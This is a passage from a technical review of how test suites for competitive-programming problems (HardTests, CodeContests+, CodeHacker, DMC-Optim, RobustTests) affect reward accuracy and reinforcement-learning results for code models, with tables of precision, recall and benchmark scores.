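Precision still improves after the revision, but the improvement in recall falls to a single program. Even with HardTests, about 40% of the accepted programs are wrong and would earn a reward in training.

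### What each kind of input adds

HardTests also graded the programs with parts of its test suite. The counts below fit the percentages it reports for GPT-4o's programs on the hardest AtCoder problems.

| Inputs in the suite | Correct programs accepted, of 300 | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 299 | 313 |
| Direct and random | 297 | 76 |
| Direct, random and hacking | 294 | 54 |

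The random inputs catch 237 more wrong programs and reject two more correct ones. The hacking inputs catch another 22 and reject another three. Both additions catch more wrong programs than they reject correct ones, but the ratio is much lower for the hacking inputs. For the 7B model on the second level of AtCoder problems, the hacking inputs reject three correct programs and catch no additional wrong ones. On the second level of Codeforces problems, however, they raise precision for the same model from 40.7% to 93.3% without lowering recall.

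HardTests reports that recall never falls by more than 2.5% in its AtCoder comparison, which is true of the averages over all difficulty levels but not of every group. The largest drop in the current tables is on the hardest Codeforces problems, where adding the random inputs lowers recall for the 14B model from 100% to 90.8% and raises precision from 13.5% to 46.6%.

Large inputs can cause tests to reject correct programs when the time limit is too tight for the machine running them. On one Codeforces problem about paths in a tree, the HardTests suite rejected three slow programs, but also the only correct one, which ran out of time. He et al. suggest using slightly smaller inputs or processors more like the contest site's.

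Some false negatives have causes other than strictness. On the third level of Codeforces problems, recall for the 7B model is only 55.6%, and it is the same with direct inputs alone, which are short and simple. Since the suites reject almost half of the correct programs on these inputs, the likely causes are wrong expected outputs or faulty checkers.

The suites also have little redundancy. When He and colleagues randomly removed 60% of the tests, precision fell by 5.94 points, compared with 0.63 points for the official AtCoder tests. The larger drop suggests that many wrong programs fail only a few of the generated tests, and that more tests of the same kind would catch more errors. He and colleagues report that testing a program takes 5.1 seconds on average, which they call negligible compared with the time spent generating rollouts and updating the model during training.

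A stronger generator may also help. On GPT-4o's programs for the hardest AtCoder problems, precision was 93.2% with tests generated by Claude 4 Sonnet and 84.2% with tests generated by GPT-4o, while recall was 96.9% and 98.0%, respectively. He and colleagues describe this as a test on 500 problems, but the GPT-4o figures are identical to those for all 653 in the first version, so the two generators may not have been tested on the same problems.

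### Programs written by people

On human submissions to Codeforces, the average precision of HardTests is slightly lower than TACO's, at 79.08% against 81.47%. Its recall is much higher, at 93.0% against 80.8%, so one might suspect that TACO gains precision only by accepting less. The number of wrong programs that each suite accepts helps to settle this. For every 100 correct programs in the sample, with precision and recall as fractions, it is

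$$100 \cdot \text{recall} \cdot \left(\frac{1}{\text{precision}} - 1\right)$$

TACO catches more of the wrong human programs than HardTests on all four difficulty levels. On the second level, TACO accepts about 8 wrong programs for every 100 correct ones in the sample, and HardTests accepts about 17. On the hardest level, HardTests has higher precision but accepts about 50 wrong programs, compared with TACO's 45.

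Some of TACO's rejections may have nothing to do with correctness, because a suite that wrongly accepts only one exact output rejects correct and incorrect programs alike. But rejecting the same share of both would leave precision unchanged, so TACO's tests must also catch some mistakes that HardTests misses.

The HardTests paper attributes this pattern to differences in the mistakes that models and people make. Large inputs are good at exposing slow programs, which are rarer among the wrong programs that people write. On Codeforces, HardTests' lead over TACO in precision falls from 19 points for the 7B model to 10 for the 14B model and 5 for GPT-4o, and HardTests trails by 2 points on programs written by people. Part of this decline occurs because a test suite has less room to improve precision when most programs are correct. Still, a model that learns to write fast programs may benefit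 less from these tests as training goes on.

### Training with each set of tests

To find out whether the better tests also produce a better model, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, twice with GRPO. Both runs used the same settings and the same roughly 5,000 problems, which appear in both collections, and differed only in the tests used to compute the reward.

The HardTests paper evaluates the models on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems that had been removed from the HardTests dataset. Pass@1 is the percentage of single attempts that succeed, and pass@10 is the percentage of problems the model solves at least once in ten attempts.

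| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.48 | 52.04 | 56.19 |
| Trained with TACO | 36.95 | 51.01 | 57.14 |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.42 | 57.89 | 64.76 |

HardTests concludes that test quality matters significantly for reinforcement learning. The results point in that direction, but the evidence is weak. The gain in pass@1 over the untrained model is less than one point. The difference in pass@10 between the two trained models is larger, at 68 problems against 60. That difference would be significant at the 5% level in a sign test only if the lower-scoring model solved at most two problems that the other missed, and the totals don't show how many it did.

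Such a test accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of problems. Each suite was used in just one training run, so another pair of runs might give a different gap. When Plesner and colleagues trained a model three to six times per setting, their intervals still extended about two points or more in each direction.

The choice of checkpoint adds further uncertainty. He and colleagues evaluated the saved copy of each model that had the highest validation reward in the first 100 steps. If the validation problems were separate from the 105, this doesn't inflate the scores directly. But validation reward is noisy, so a lucky choice of checkpoint in one run can change the gap between the two models. The validation curve was generally higher with HardTests, but this is weak evidence if each run used its own test suite for validation, because TACO rejects more correct programs and would produce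 a lower curve even for an equally good model.

Another experiment in the paper gives a rough idea of the noise. He et al. fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own solutions to 4,989 problems, one per problem. In one version every solution had passed HardTests, in another all had failed, and in a third they chose solutions at random.

| Solutions used for fine-tuning | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.48 | 56.19 |
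| Passed the tests | 36.00 | 60.00 |
| Chosen at random | 32.75 | 57.14 |
| Failed the tests | 34.00 | 54.92 |

The random set's pass@1 is 1.25 points below the failing set's, although the random set mixes passing and failing solutions and should score between the other two. If that difference is due to chance, the 0.94-point gain from reinforcement learning could be too. The passing set did better than the others on both measures, which suggests that the test results are informative, but all three versions lowered pass@1.

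Even a reliable difference between the two GRPO runs wouldn't show that strictness caused it. TACO's tests reject many correct programs, and the gain may come from rewarding those programs. The runs were also too short to show much about persistent errors. If each step used 32 problems, as the reported batch size suggests, 100 steps covered about 3,200 problems, each at most once, so a wrong program that passes the tests had little opportunity to be rewarded repeatedly.

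### Learning from a stronger model

Filtering by tests didn't help when the smaller model learned from a stronger one. In the first version of the paper, He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, using one solution per problem. Training on all 46,600 solutions raised pass@1 on the same 105 problems from 16.95 to 32.86, while training on only the 13,000 that HardTests accepted raised it to 25.24. Pass@10 rose from 27.62 to 53.33 with all the solutions and to 39.05 with only the accepted ones.

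He and colleagues conclude that the amount of data matters more than its correctness in this setting. A wrong solution from a strong model may still contain useful reasoning, and in fine-tuning it doesn't displace a correct one, as it can when GRPO compares rollouts within a group. But the filtered set was also less than a third of the size, and not all the missing solutions had failed tests. HardTests had suites for only about 26,600 problems, so roughly 20,000 solutions must have been dropped because there were no tests for them. The experiment shows that discarding most of the data hurt more than the filter helped, but without a random sample of the same size for comparison, it can't show whether 13,000 accepted solutions are better than 13,000 unfiltered ones.

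## CodeContests+: replacing invalid tests, then attacking the replacement

DeepMind released CodeContests with its AlphaCode system in 2022. It is one of the two older collections in the HardTests comparison and contains 13,610 contest problems with about 100 tests each. Most of these tests come from mutation, the random alteration of existing inputs.

Mutation changes test inputs without checking them against the problem's rules. Suppose an input lists which tasks must come before which others, and the problem asks for a possible order and guarantees that one exists. The input might place task 1 before task 2 and task 2 before task 3. If the mutation changes the 3 to a 1, task 2 must come both before and after task 1, so no order is possible. The test still has an expected output, and correct programs can fail it.

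*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked 1.18 million of the generated tests in CodeContests and found that only 67.1% satisfied the constraints of their problems. CodeContests also has no checkers, which are programs that decide whether an output is correct, although about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces accept several answers. If tasks 1 and 2 must both come before task 3, the orders 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 are both correct, but a text comparison accepts only one.

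These two defects made many of the test suites useless. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems that Wang and colleagues evaluated, the tests accepted at most 10% of the correct submissions. They also rejected at least 90% of the wrong ones, because they rejected nearly everything. Youden's index on these problems is at most 0.1. Even if all the other suites accepted every correct program, the average true positive rate over the 10,166 problems would be no more than 65%. Replacement tests had to stop rejecting correct programs before making them stricter could be useful.

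### Generator, validator and checker

Wang and colleagues replaced all the tests using a system of three agents, here meaning language models that work in several steps and revise their output after feedback. The researchers kept 11,690 problems and dropped the rest, including those without a correct submission.

The generator agent lists the constraints in the problem statement and the mistakes that contestants might make. It then writes a program that produces inputs, together with about 20 commands that run it with different settings to produce inputs ranging from small to the largest allowed. Running a command again with a new random seed gives another input of the same kind.

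The validator agent writes an input validator like the one in HardTests. When an input fails, the validator reports the violated constraint and, where possible, the line. The generator agent receives this report and revises its program until every input passes. A reference solution then produces the expected outputs.

The checker agent decides whether a problem has several valid answers. If so, it writes a checker specific to that problem. Otherwise, it picks one of eight ready-made checkers, such as one that allows small differences between decimal numbers. In one Codeforces problem, the solver must pave part of a garden so that the paving connects certain squares and destroys as few flowers as possible. Its checker confirms that the paving covers and connects those squares and destroys no more flowers than the reference answer.

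Wang and colleagues test a checker by giving it the sample output from the problem statement. If the checker rejects that output, the agent must revise it. Most of the faulty checkers they saw rejected correct answers, and the agent couldn't fix all of them.

### Constraints that the validator misses

Wang and colleagues similarly test the validator by running it on the sample inputs. Those inputs are valid, so a validator that rejects one must be wrong. But a validator that overlooks a constraint still accepts every sample, and Wang and colleagues had no automatic way to detect this error.

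The paper's example validator has the same weakness. It checks inputs for a map-coloring problem whose statement guarantees at most 35 maps per input and no overlapping countries. The validator never counts the maps, and its overlap check misses two countries with identical borders.

*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes two more faulty validators from CodeContests+. One is for a problem about a social network of up to 2,000 people with at most 100,000 friendships. The validator allows a friendship between every pair, almost 2 million in total, so a correct program designed for the stated limit could run out of time. The other validator is too strict. It rejects inputs with memory blocks of size 1, which the problem allows. This removes valid tests, so a program that mishandles blocks of that size can pass.

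Wang and colleagues list 100% of the tests in CodeContests+ as valid because all of them passed the dataset's own validators. Shi and colleagues corrected the validators for a sample of 2,000 problems and found that 99.66% of the tests were valid, compared with 71.41% for CodeContests. The remaining invalid tests probably belong to a few problems, since a faulty validator can let through many bad inputs for the same problem.

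A later benchmark from ByteDance, *AetherCode* (2025), uses the same system, but people check each validator by hand. The generated tests still missed some wrong programs in its collection of more than 30,000 solutions, so the developers recruited 67 competitive programmers to write tests for those programs.

### Results on 1.72 million submissions

To evaluate the new tests, Wang and colleagues used human contestants' submissions that CodeContests labels as correct or incorrect. They took up to 100 of each kind per problem and excluded problems with fewer than ten of either. This left 10,166 problems and 1.72 million submissions, and the evaluation required more than 300 million program runs.

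They then counted the problems whose tests exceeded a given threshold on both true positive rate and true negative rate. With an average of 25 tests per problem, CodeContests+ had over 80% more such problems than CodeContests, which has four times as many tests. With 98 tests per problem, it had almost twice as many. If both comparisons use the same threshold, going from 25 to 98 tests increased the number of such problems by at most about 11%.

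The small effect is plausible because the larger versions repeat the same 20 or so commands with new random seeds, which adds more inputs of each kind but no new kinds. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) also found the tests in CodeContests+ too similar to one another and tried to replace them with more varied ones.

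Shi and colleagues took measurements that help separate the effect of removing invalid tests from that of writing new ones. They removed the invalid tests from both collections, supplied corrected checkers, and ran C++ submissions for 1,000 problems that use a standard comparison of outputs and 1,000 that need a custom checker. The figures are percentages.

| Tests | Standard comparison: true positive / true negative rate | Custom checker: true positive / true negative rate |
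|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, valid tests only | 98.96 / 76.33 | 84.73 / 77.69 |
| CodeContests+, valid tests only | 96.02 / 85.72 | 96.62 / 84.04 |

On problems with a standard comparison, the valid tests in CodeContests accept almost all correct programs, so deleting the invalid tests would have removed most of the false negatives there. The new tests catch more wrong programs but also reject 3 percentage points more of the correct ones. On problems with a custom checker, the new tests catch more wrong programs and reject fewer correct ones. Overall, replacing the tests reduced both kinds of error, false negatives more than false positives.

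*AutoCode* (2025), a later system that also combines a generator, a validator and a checker, claims more than 98% agreement with official verdicts. That figure is hard to compare with these rates because it depends on the share of submissions that were correct.

### Training a 32B model

Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model than those in the HardTests experiments, once with each collection. They first fine-tuned it on reasoning examples, then used DAPO, the variant of GRPO that discards groups whose rewards are all equal. A program earned +1 if it passed every test and −1 otherwise. The table shows the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved per attempt, averaged over 15 attempts.

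| Tests used in training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 0.958 | 0.786 | 0.329 |
| CodeContests+ | 0.965 | 0.812 | 0.340 |

The gains are 0.7, 2.6 and 1.1 percentage points. Averaging over 15 attempts removes much of the noise in the scores. As with HardTests, it doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from training only once with each collection.

It is also unclear whether both runs used the same problems. Wang and colleagues write in one passage that the two sets of problems were identical, but in another that they compared the original CodeContests with CodeContests+HQ, a subset of problems on which the new tests have true positive and true negative rates of at least 0.9. Both statements can be true if they trained on this subset twice, once with the old tests and once with the new ones, in which case the gains come from the tests alone.

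If only the CodeContests+ run used the filtered subset, that run had better tests and also excluded every problem on which those tests work badly. The other run would have included thousands of problems on which almost no program can earn a reward. DAPO discards most of the groups from such problems, so they waste computing time more than they mislead the model. Some of the gain could then come from dropping bad problems, which requires no new tests. A third run, using the old tests only on problems where they are reliable, would show how much of the gain comes from dropping bad problems.

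On either interpretation, the experiment provides little evidence about strictness, because the CodeContests tests already rejected nearly every wrong program on the dataset's 4,000 worst problems but did not reward correct ones.

### Klear-CodeTest: two solutions instead of a validator

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-CodeTest*, avoid the validator and its blind spots by running every generated input through two reference solutions and keeping it only if the outputs agree. If the outputs disagree, the language model revises its generator, up to three times. The resulting collection has 27,965 problems, with an average of 86 tests each.

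HardTests also compares reference solutions, but only after a validator has checked the inputs. The comparison can catch an invalid input that the validator missed because it didn't check the relevant constraint, but only if the two solutions give different outputs. Otherwise, the invalid input stays in the test set.

When a problem has several valid answers, agreement also requires a good checker. Fu and colleagues generated checkers for 700 such problems and counted a checker as valid if more than 95% of 100 tests passed with it. Only 334 met that standard. After a language model reviewed and repaired the checkers, 426 met it, and about two in five still did not.

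Fu and colleagues report a true positive rate of 91.4% and a true negative rate of 87.8% for their tests, compared with 89.1% and 84.3% for CodeContests. These figures are hard to interpret. The programs came from language models and had no official verdicts, so Fu and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed both the CodeContests tests and their own. By that definition, both suites accept every correct program, and both true positive rates should be 100%. Either the description or the calculation must be wrong.

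Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with DAPO, using 16 tests per problem in each run. The model solved 54.1% of LiveCodeBench problems before training, 57.3% after training with the tests that came with the problems, and 59.1% after training with the new tests. They removed problems on which no attempt passed, so suites that reject everything can't explain the 1.8-point difference between the two runs. But they did this separately for each set of tests and then kept 3,000 problems for each run, so the two runs may have used different problems.

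### How CodeHacker searches for errors

In a sample studied by Shi and colleagues, CodeContests+ still accepts about 15% of the wrong submissions. They built CodeHacker to look for inputs that make these programs fail. The name comes from Codeforces contests, where contestants can "hack" a rival's program by submitting an input on which it fails.

CodeHacker first tests the validator and the checker, because a fault in either could make a correct program look broken. A language model tries to write invalid inputs that the validator accepts and valid inputs that it rejects. It also tries to write wrong outputs that the checker accepts and correct outputs that it rejects. Whenever an attempt succeeds, the model rewrites the faulty validator or checker, and it stops after a set number of failed attempts in a row. A person had to write or repair the validator or checker in fewer than 5% of cases,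 mostly on hard problems.

CodeHacker then attacks submissions that passed the CodeContests+ tests but were officially judged incorrect. A model reads the code, runs it on small inputs to confirm a suspected error, and uses Python to calculate, for example, whether a number will overflow its data type. It then writes a program that generates a full-size input to exploit the error. CodeHacker also tries random inputs near the problem's limits and has a special method for programs that compare texts by their hashes, since two different texts can have the same hash. An attack succeeds if the input is valid, the reference solution handles it, and the submission fails.

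One of these submissions was for a problem that asks for four different positive numbers that add up to N, at least three of which must be products of two different primes. The program always prints 6, 10, 14 and N − 30. This works for most values of N above 30, but when N is 36, 40 or 44, the last number repeats one of the others. Random tests would probably miss all three values, but someone who reads the code can find them with simple arithmetic.

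DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the submissions when it reasoned before answering and 23.8% when it didn't. GPT-5-Mini broke 51.4%.

### Before and after the attack

Shi and colleagues report each step separately for the 1,000 problems that need a custom checker.

| Tests and tools | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ as released | 95.34% | 82.18% |
| With corrected validators | 95.50% | 82.08% |
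| With corrected checkers as well | 96.62% | 84.04% |
| With the new attack inputs as well | 96.38% | 96.05% |

Correcting the validators slightly lowered the true negative rate because some wrong programs had failed only on invalid inputs. The attack inputs had by far the largest effect, raising the true negative rate by 12 points and lowering the true positive rate by 0.24 points. On the 1,000 problems with a standard comparison, they raised the true negative rate from 85.72% to 96.31% and lowered the true positive rate from 96.02% to 95.86%.

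But the increase in the true negative rate probably overstates how well the new tests catch other wrong programs. CodeHacker attacks submissions that the old tests wrongly accepted, which are the false positives that lower the true negative rate. Shi and colleagues don't describe a separate set of submissions for measuring this rate. If they used the same ones, every successful attack raised the rate, even if its input would never catch another program. The model writes new programs during training, and their mistakes may be different.

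The attack inputs seem to have a smaller effect on programs written by language models. Adding them lowered the share of programs that passed by 1.7 points for DeepSeek V3.2, from 83.3% to 81.6%, and by 3.5 points for Qwen3-32B without reasoning, from 51.0% to 47.5%. If every program that newly failed was wrong, the attack inputs raised the share of wrong programs caught by 5 to 9 points for each of the five models compared. This is less than the 11 to 12 points measured on human submissions, but the inputs also work on programs they probably weren't written for.

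In *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use known correct and wrong submissions to improve a test generator over several rounds. They report a true positive rate of 89.37% and a true negative rate of 90.89% on 11 million submissions, with only about 40 tests per problem. They evaluated the tests on the entire pool of submissions, so the measurement here too appears to include the submissions that guided the improvements.

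Shi and colleagues argue that the small loss in the true positive rate isn't a drawback, because the rejected programs contain errors that the official tests missed. Wang and colleagues did find an officially accepted submission that prints 2 instead of 3 on one of their generated inputs, and *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports similar cases among problems from the same source. Competitive programmers also inspected 600 of the attack inputs and found all of them valid. But none of this explains why the tests rejected about 4% of the submissions labeled correct even before the attack.

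### Training with the attack inputs

To test the effect on training, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the CodeContests+ tests and again with the attack inputs added. They trained on Codeforces problems and evaluated on 287 AtCoder problems from LiveCodeBench. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of problems solved on the first attempt and within five attempts.

| Model | Easy (67) | Medium (68) | Hard (152) | All (287) |
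|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61 / 65 | 43 / 50 | 18 / 38 | 122 / 153 |
| Trained with CodeContests+ | 63 / 65 | 40 / 51 | 23 / 41 | 126 / 157 |
| Trained with attack inputs added | 63 / 66 | 45 / 55 | 26 / 42 | 134 / 163 |

Training with the attack inputs came out ahead by eight problems on the first attempt and by six within five attempts. These margins are small and may be chance. The first-attempt scores are all whole numbers of problems, which suggests they come from a single attempt per problem, and a model that solves a problem once may fail it the next time. On medium problems, the model trained with CodeContests+ solved three fewer than the untrained model on the first attempt, which may also be chance.

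In a broader comparison, Zhang, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 problems from CodeContests+, using tests from different methods. They chose problems that the model solved in 20% to 90% of its attempts before this training, which excluded problems where the tests rejected every attempt.

| Source of the tests | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|
| HardTests method | 65.25 |
| CodeContests+ | 65.41 |
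| Written directly by a language model | 65.75 |
| CodeContests-O | 66.21 |
| Their own method, same type of reward | 67.84 |
| Their own method, partial reward added | 68.39 |

The first four scores are within a point of one another. HardTests and CodeContests+ scored slightly below the tests that a language model wrote directly, and CodeContests-O, which also uses generator programs, scored about half a point above those directly written tests. Once the unusable problems are gone, the differences between these suites seem to matter little for training.

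Their own method, like CodeHacker, starts from wrong programs. A language model writes faulty solutions to each problem, and the system keeps those that pass some but not all of the existing tests. The model then writes inputs to break them. With an ordinary reward, these tests gave 2.4 points more than the CodeContests+ tests. The partial reward, which gives a program that fails some tests a small amount for those it passes, added another half point. Both results in favor of targeted tests come from the methods' own developers, but the two studies used different models and different ways of finding wrong programs.

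## How many correct programs a stricter suite may reject

CodeHacker's attack inputs rejected very few submissions labeled correct, but each input targeted a particular faulty program. Tests generated in bulk usually reject more correct submissions, and developers have to decide how many to lose. Researchers at Meta set an explicit limit for DMC-Optim, a dataset they describe in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*. They wanted to train models to write faster programs, but first they needed tests that reliably separate correct programs from wrong ones.

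The researchers started with 12,275 CodeContests problems and kept 2,723. They dropped 8,347 of the other 9,552 before adding any tests. Some of these overlapped with benchmarks or had unclear statements, and many did not have both correct and wrong Python solutions that behaved as labeled when the researchers reran them. For the problems that remained, a language model wrote programs that generate small inputs and edge cases. This produced 430,215 extra correctness tests before filtering, or about 110 per problem.

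### One failure, three explanations

DMC-Optim has no input validator. Its pipeline runs each batch of 15 inputs through up to ten human solutions labeled correct, and keeps the batch if at least two of them agree on every output. That is a low bar, so a new test can still fail many of the other solutions. A failure of this kind has three possible explanations:

- **A bad test.** The input breaks the problem's rules, or it is so large that correct programs run out of time.
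- **A mislabeled solution.** The program is wrong, and the original tests missed the error.
- **An unsuitable problem.** Several outputs are valid, but DMC-Optim has no custom checkers and accepts only one.

In the leap-year task, program A fails a bad test and program B fails a valid one, but the results alone don't show which test is bad.

The Meta researchers therefore looked for patterns in which tests rejected which solutions. Solutions that are rejected together by several different tests probably share a mistake, but if a single test rejects many solutions, the test is more likely to be too slow, invalid or ambiguous.

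### Filters for tests, solutions and problems

The pipeline turns these patterns into fixed rules, which it applies in the order shown.

| What the filter removes | Condition | Cap on removals |
|---|---|---|
| Slow extra tests | More than 20% of the solutions labeled correct time out | 25% of the problem's extra tests |
| Other suspicious extra tests | More than 40% of them crash or give a wrong output | 30% of the extra tests still left |
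| Solutions labeled correct | They fail the remaining suite | None |
| Solutions labeled wrong | They pass the remaining suite | None |
| Whole problems | Fewer than five correct solutions remain, more than 25% of them are lost, or at least 5% of the wrong ones still pass | None |

The filters remove the worst tests first and never remove original ones. The 25% limit on lost correct solutions applies to each problem separately. If every lost solution was in fact correct, the true positive rate on a problem the filters keep could be as low as 75%.

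The researchers chose these thresholds by studying small samples of problems by hand, and made sure enough problems remained for training. The 25% limit is a judgment, since no experiment compared it with other limits. They argue that much stricter filtering would favor easy problems, because on hard problems the original tests miss subtle errors and new tests cause the most disagreement.

The filters remove every correct solution that fails the suite and every wrong solution that passes it, so the remaining solutions can't be used to measure the suite's errors. The researchers therefore measured the effect of the new tests before filtering, on a random sample of 300 problems, 257 of which had received extra tests.

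| Average over 257 problems | Original tests | Unfiltered extra tests added |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions labeled wrong that pass | 8.27% | 2.11% |
| Solutions labeled correct that pass | 99.99% | 89.98% |

If the labels are right, the extra tests made the suites slightly worse overall, lowering Youden's index from 0.92 to 0.88. Almost half of the problems lost no correct solutions, while the 34 problems where the share of correct solutions accepted fell by more than 25 percentage points account for over half of the total loss. Removing a minority of problems can therefore recover much of that loss.

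The limit on wrong solutions can also exclude problems whose tests have greatly improved. On one problem, the extra tests reduced the share of wrong solutions that pass from 53.45% to 5.03% and rejected no correct ones. The rules still exclude this problem because 5.03% is just above the 5% limit.

### Three problems from DMC-Optim

The researchers examined another 50 problems more closely. The three below show the effect of the unfiltered extra tests and the final decision.

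| Problem | Wrong solutions that pass | Correct solutions that pass | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| train/103 | 32.91% → 0% | 100% → 98.28% | Keep |
| train/77 | 20.28% → 3.00% | 100% → 80.52% | Keep |
| train/67 | 5.26% → 0% | 100% → 11.76% | Remove |

On train/103, the new tests catch 26 wrong solutions and reject three of about 174 solutions labeled correct. Manual inspection showed that those three contain errors, so the tests rejected no program known to be correct.

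On problem train/67, the extra tests catch one wrong solution but reject 15 of the 17 solutions labeled correct, mostly because the inputs are so large that the programs run out of time. The filter for slow tests can remove at most a quarter of the extra tests, which was too few to prevent these rejections.

On train/77, the new tests reject 30 of 154 solutions labeled correct, which is within the 25% limit. The table shows what this trade would mean in training for 1,000 rollouts if 10% or 50% of them are correct. Both cases assume that all the labels are right and that the same error rates apply to a model's programs. The last column gives J/σ, the expected difference in advantage between a correct and a wrong program.

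| Correct rollouts | Tests | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Precision | J/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Original | 100 | 183 | 35% | 1.77 |
| 10% | Extra tests added | 81 | 27 | 75% | 2.50 |
| 50% | Original | 500 | 101 | 83% | 1.63 |
| 50% | Extra tests added | 403 | 15 | 96% | 1.57 |

Precision improves in both cases, but the difference in advantage increases only for the weaker model. If 90% of the rollouts were correct, the difference would fall from 2.94 to 1.74, because the extra tests would reject many correct programs and there would be few wrong ones left to reject.

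J/σ is based on the assumption that errors are random. If the tests misjudge the same kinds of solution every time, the stricter suite is probably better. As in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a model can learn to avoid a kind of correct solution that is always rejected, but training does not discourage a kind of wrong solution that always passes.

The labels may also be wrong. The researchers describe train/77 as a hard problem whose original tests missed many subtleties, which suggests that at least some of the 30 rejected solutions contain errors. They don't report how many, so the true loss of correct solutions could be between 0% and 19.48%. On a similar problem, train/120, the stricter suite reduced the share of wrong solutions that pass from 5.00% to 0.56%, but it also rejected 35 of 133 solutions labeled correct. That is two more than the limit allows, so a few uncertain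 labels can determine whether a problem like this is kept.

### Training with the extra correctness tests

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* also compares models trained with the original tests alone to models trained with the filtered correctness tests added. In this comparison, the reward depends only on correctness. The figures are the percentage of single attempts that succeed.

| Model | Evaluation | Original tests | Extra tests added |
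|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 302 DMC-Optim problems | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 302 DMC-Optim problems | 54.8 | 56.4 |
| CWM 32B | 302 DMC-Optim problems | 69.8 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | LiveCodeBench | 44.2 | 42.6 |
| CWM 32B | LiveCodeBench | 56.4 | 55.3 |

The runs went through about 1,000 training problems roughly 30 times, so persistent errors had many chances to affect the model. The researchers' estimates from repeated training runs imply that a difference between two single runs must be at least about 2.0 points for the 7B model and 1.6 points for CWM to be significant. The DMC-Optim gains exceed these thresholds for both models, though only just for CWM.

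The DMC-Optim evaluation includes tests from the same generator as the training tests, so the models may have learned patterns in that generator's tests as well as better programming. On LiveCodeBench, which has its own tests, both models did slightly worse. With about 300 problems in each evaluation, a single score is uncertain by about 4 points, so neither the gains nor the losses reliably predict results on new problems.

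### Tests derived from faulty programs

DMC-Optim limits how many bad tests enter the suite. Zhang and colleagues' method, RobustTests, which performed best in their comparison of test sources, also changes the reward so that bad tests do less harm.

The system begins with faulty programs that pass some but not all of the original tests. Kimi K2, a language model, writes them given the problem and a correct solution. The system uses three prompts, for programs that fail on edge cases, hidden logical paths or special inputs, and runs each prompt three times. If several programs have the same pattern of passes and failures, it keeps only one.

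The model then writes tests that the correct solution should pass and at least one faulty program should fail. The system adds these to the original tests, uses a validator to remove invalid inputs, and recomputes the expected outputs with the reference solution. It also drops tests that every faulty program passes.

To choose a small set of tests, the system lists the faulty programs that fail each test. A clustering algorithm groups tests with similar lists, and the system takes tests from each group in turn. For one AtCoder problem, the system had 177 original tests, 75 new tests and 12 faulty programs. The validator removed two tests, and the check against faulty programs removed another two. The system selected 40 of the remaining 248.

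Zhang and colleagues tested the two main steps separately, with about 40 tests per problem and an ordinary pass-or-fail reward.

| Tests used to train Qwen3-32B | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|
| Existing CodeContests+ tests | 65.41 |
| New tests added, without selection for variety | 66.82 |
| Existing tests only, selected for variety | 66.91 |
| New tests added and selected for variety | 67.84 |

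Selecting a more varied set of existing tests gave 1.5 of the 2.4 points gained, so developers may get much of the benefit without generating new tests, and without the invalid inputs that come with them. But the paper gives only one score per setting and no uncertainty estimates, so the exact split is unreliable.

### Partial credit for an imperfect suite

The validator rejected about 30% of the generated tests, but manual inspection found that about 10% of those it accepted were also invalid. If the invalid tests were spread randomly, 98.5% of suites with 40 tests would contain at least one. Since the model could still earn full rewards on many problems, the invalid tests must be concentrated in some of the suites, or correct programs must often pass them.

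The AtCoder problem shows how a bad test gets through. Its input describes a tree (a network without loops) and gives each vertex's total distance to all the others. The task is to find the length of every connection, and the problem guarantees that these lengths are whole numbers of at least 1. One generated test breaks this guarantee. Its tree is a chain of eight vertices, and the totals for the first two are 32 and 28. The second vertex is closer than the first to seven of the vertices and farther from one, so the two totals must differ by six times the length of the connection between them. Since they differ by 4, that length would have to be 4/6.

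The validator checks the shape of the tree and the range of the numbers, but not whether suitable lengths exist. The reference solution prints 0 for the first connection, and the resulting test rejected correct programs written by Qwen3-32B. A test that the paper presents as useful seems to have the same defect. In its chain of six vertices, the first two totals are 15 and 12, so the first connection would have a length of 3/4.

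To reduce the harm from such tests, Zhang and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail reward with

$$r = \begin{cases} 1.1 & \text{if the program passes all tests} \\ -0.1 & \text{if it passes none} \\ 0.1 \times \text{share of tests passed} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With partial credit, a correct program that fails one bad test out of 40 gets a reward of 0.0975. If the other seven programs in its group are wrong and pass half of the tests, they get 0.05 each. The correct program then gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. With a pass-or-fail reward, all eight would fail and the model would learn nothing from them.

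Partial credit helps much less if another program in the group passes every test. If one of the seven wrong programs instead earns 1.1, the correct program's advantage is −0.26, compared with −0.38 under a pass-or-fail reward, so the update still makes the correct program less probable.

They compared both rewards on three sets of tests.

| Tests | LiveCodeBench, pass-or-fail reward | LiveCodeBench, partial credit |
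|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 65.41 | 66.30 |
| RobustTests | 67.84 | 68.39 |
| RobustTests without the validator | 66.02 | 67.21 |

Partial credit helps most without the validator, when the suite contains the most invalid tests. This fits the idea that partial credit makes training less sensitive to those tests. But the gains differ by less than a point, and partial credit could help even with perfect tests by providing a signal when no program passes all of them. It doesn't replace validation, since removing the validator still lowers performance by 1.2 points with partial credit, compared with 1.8 without it.

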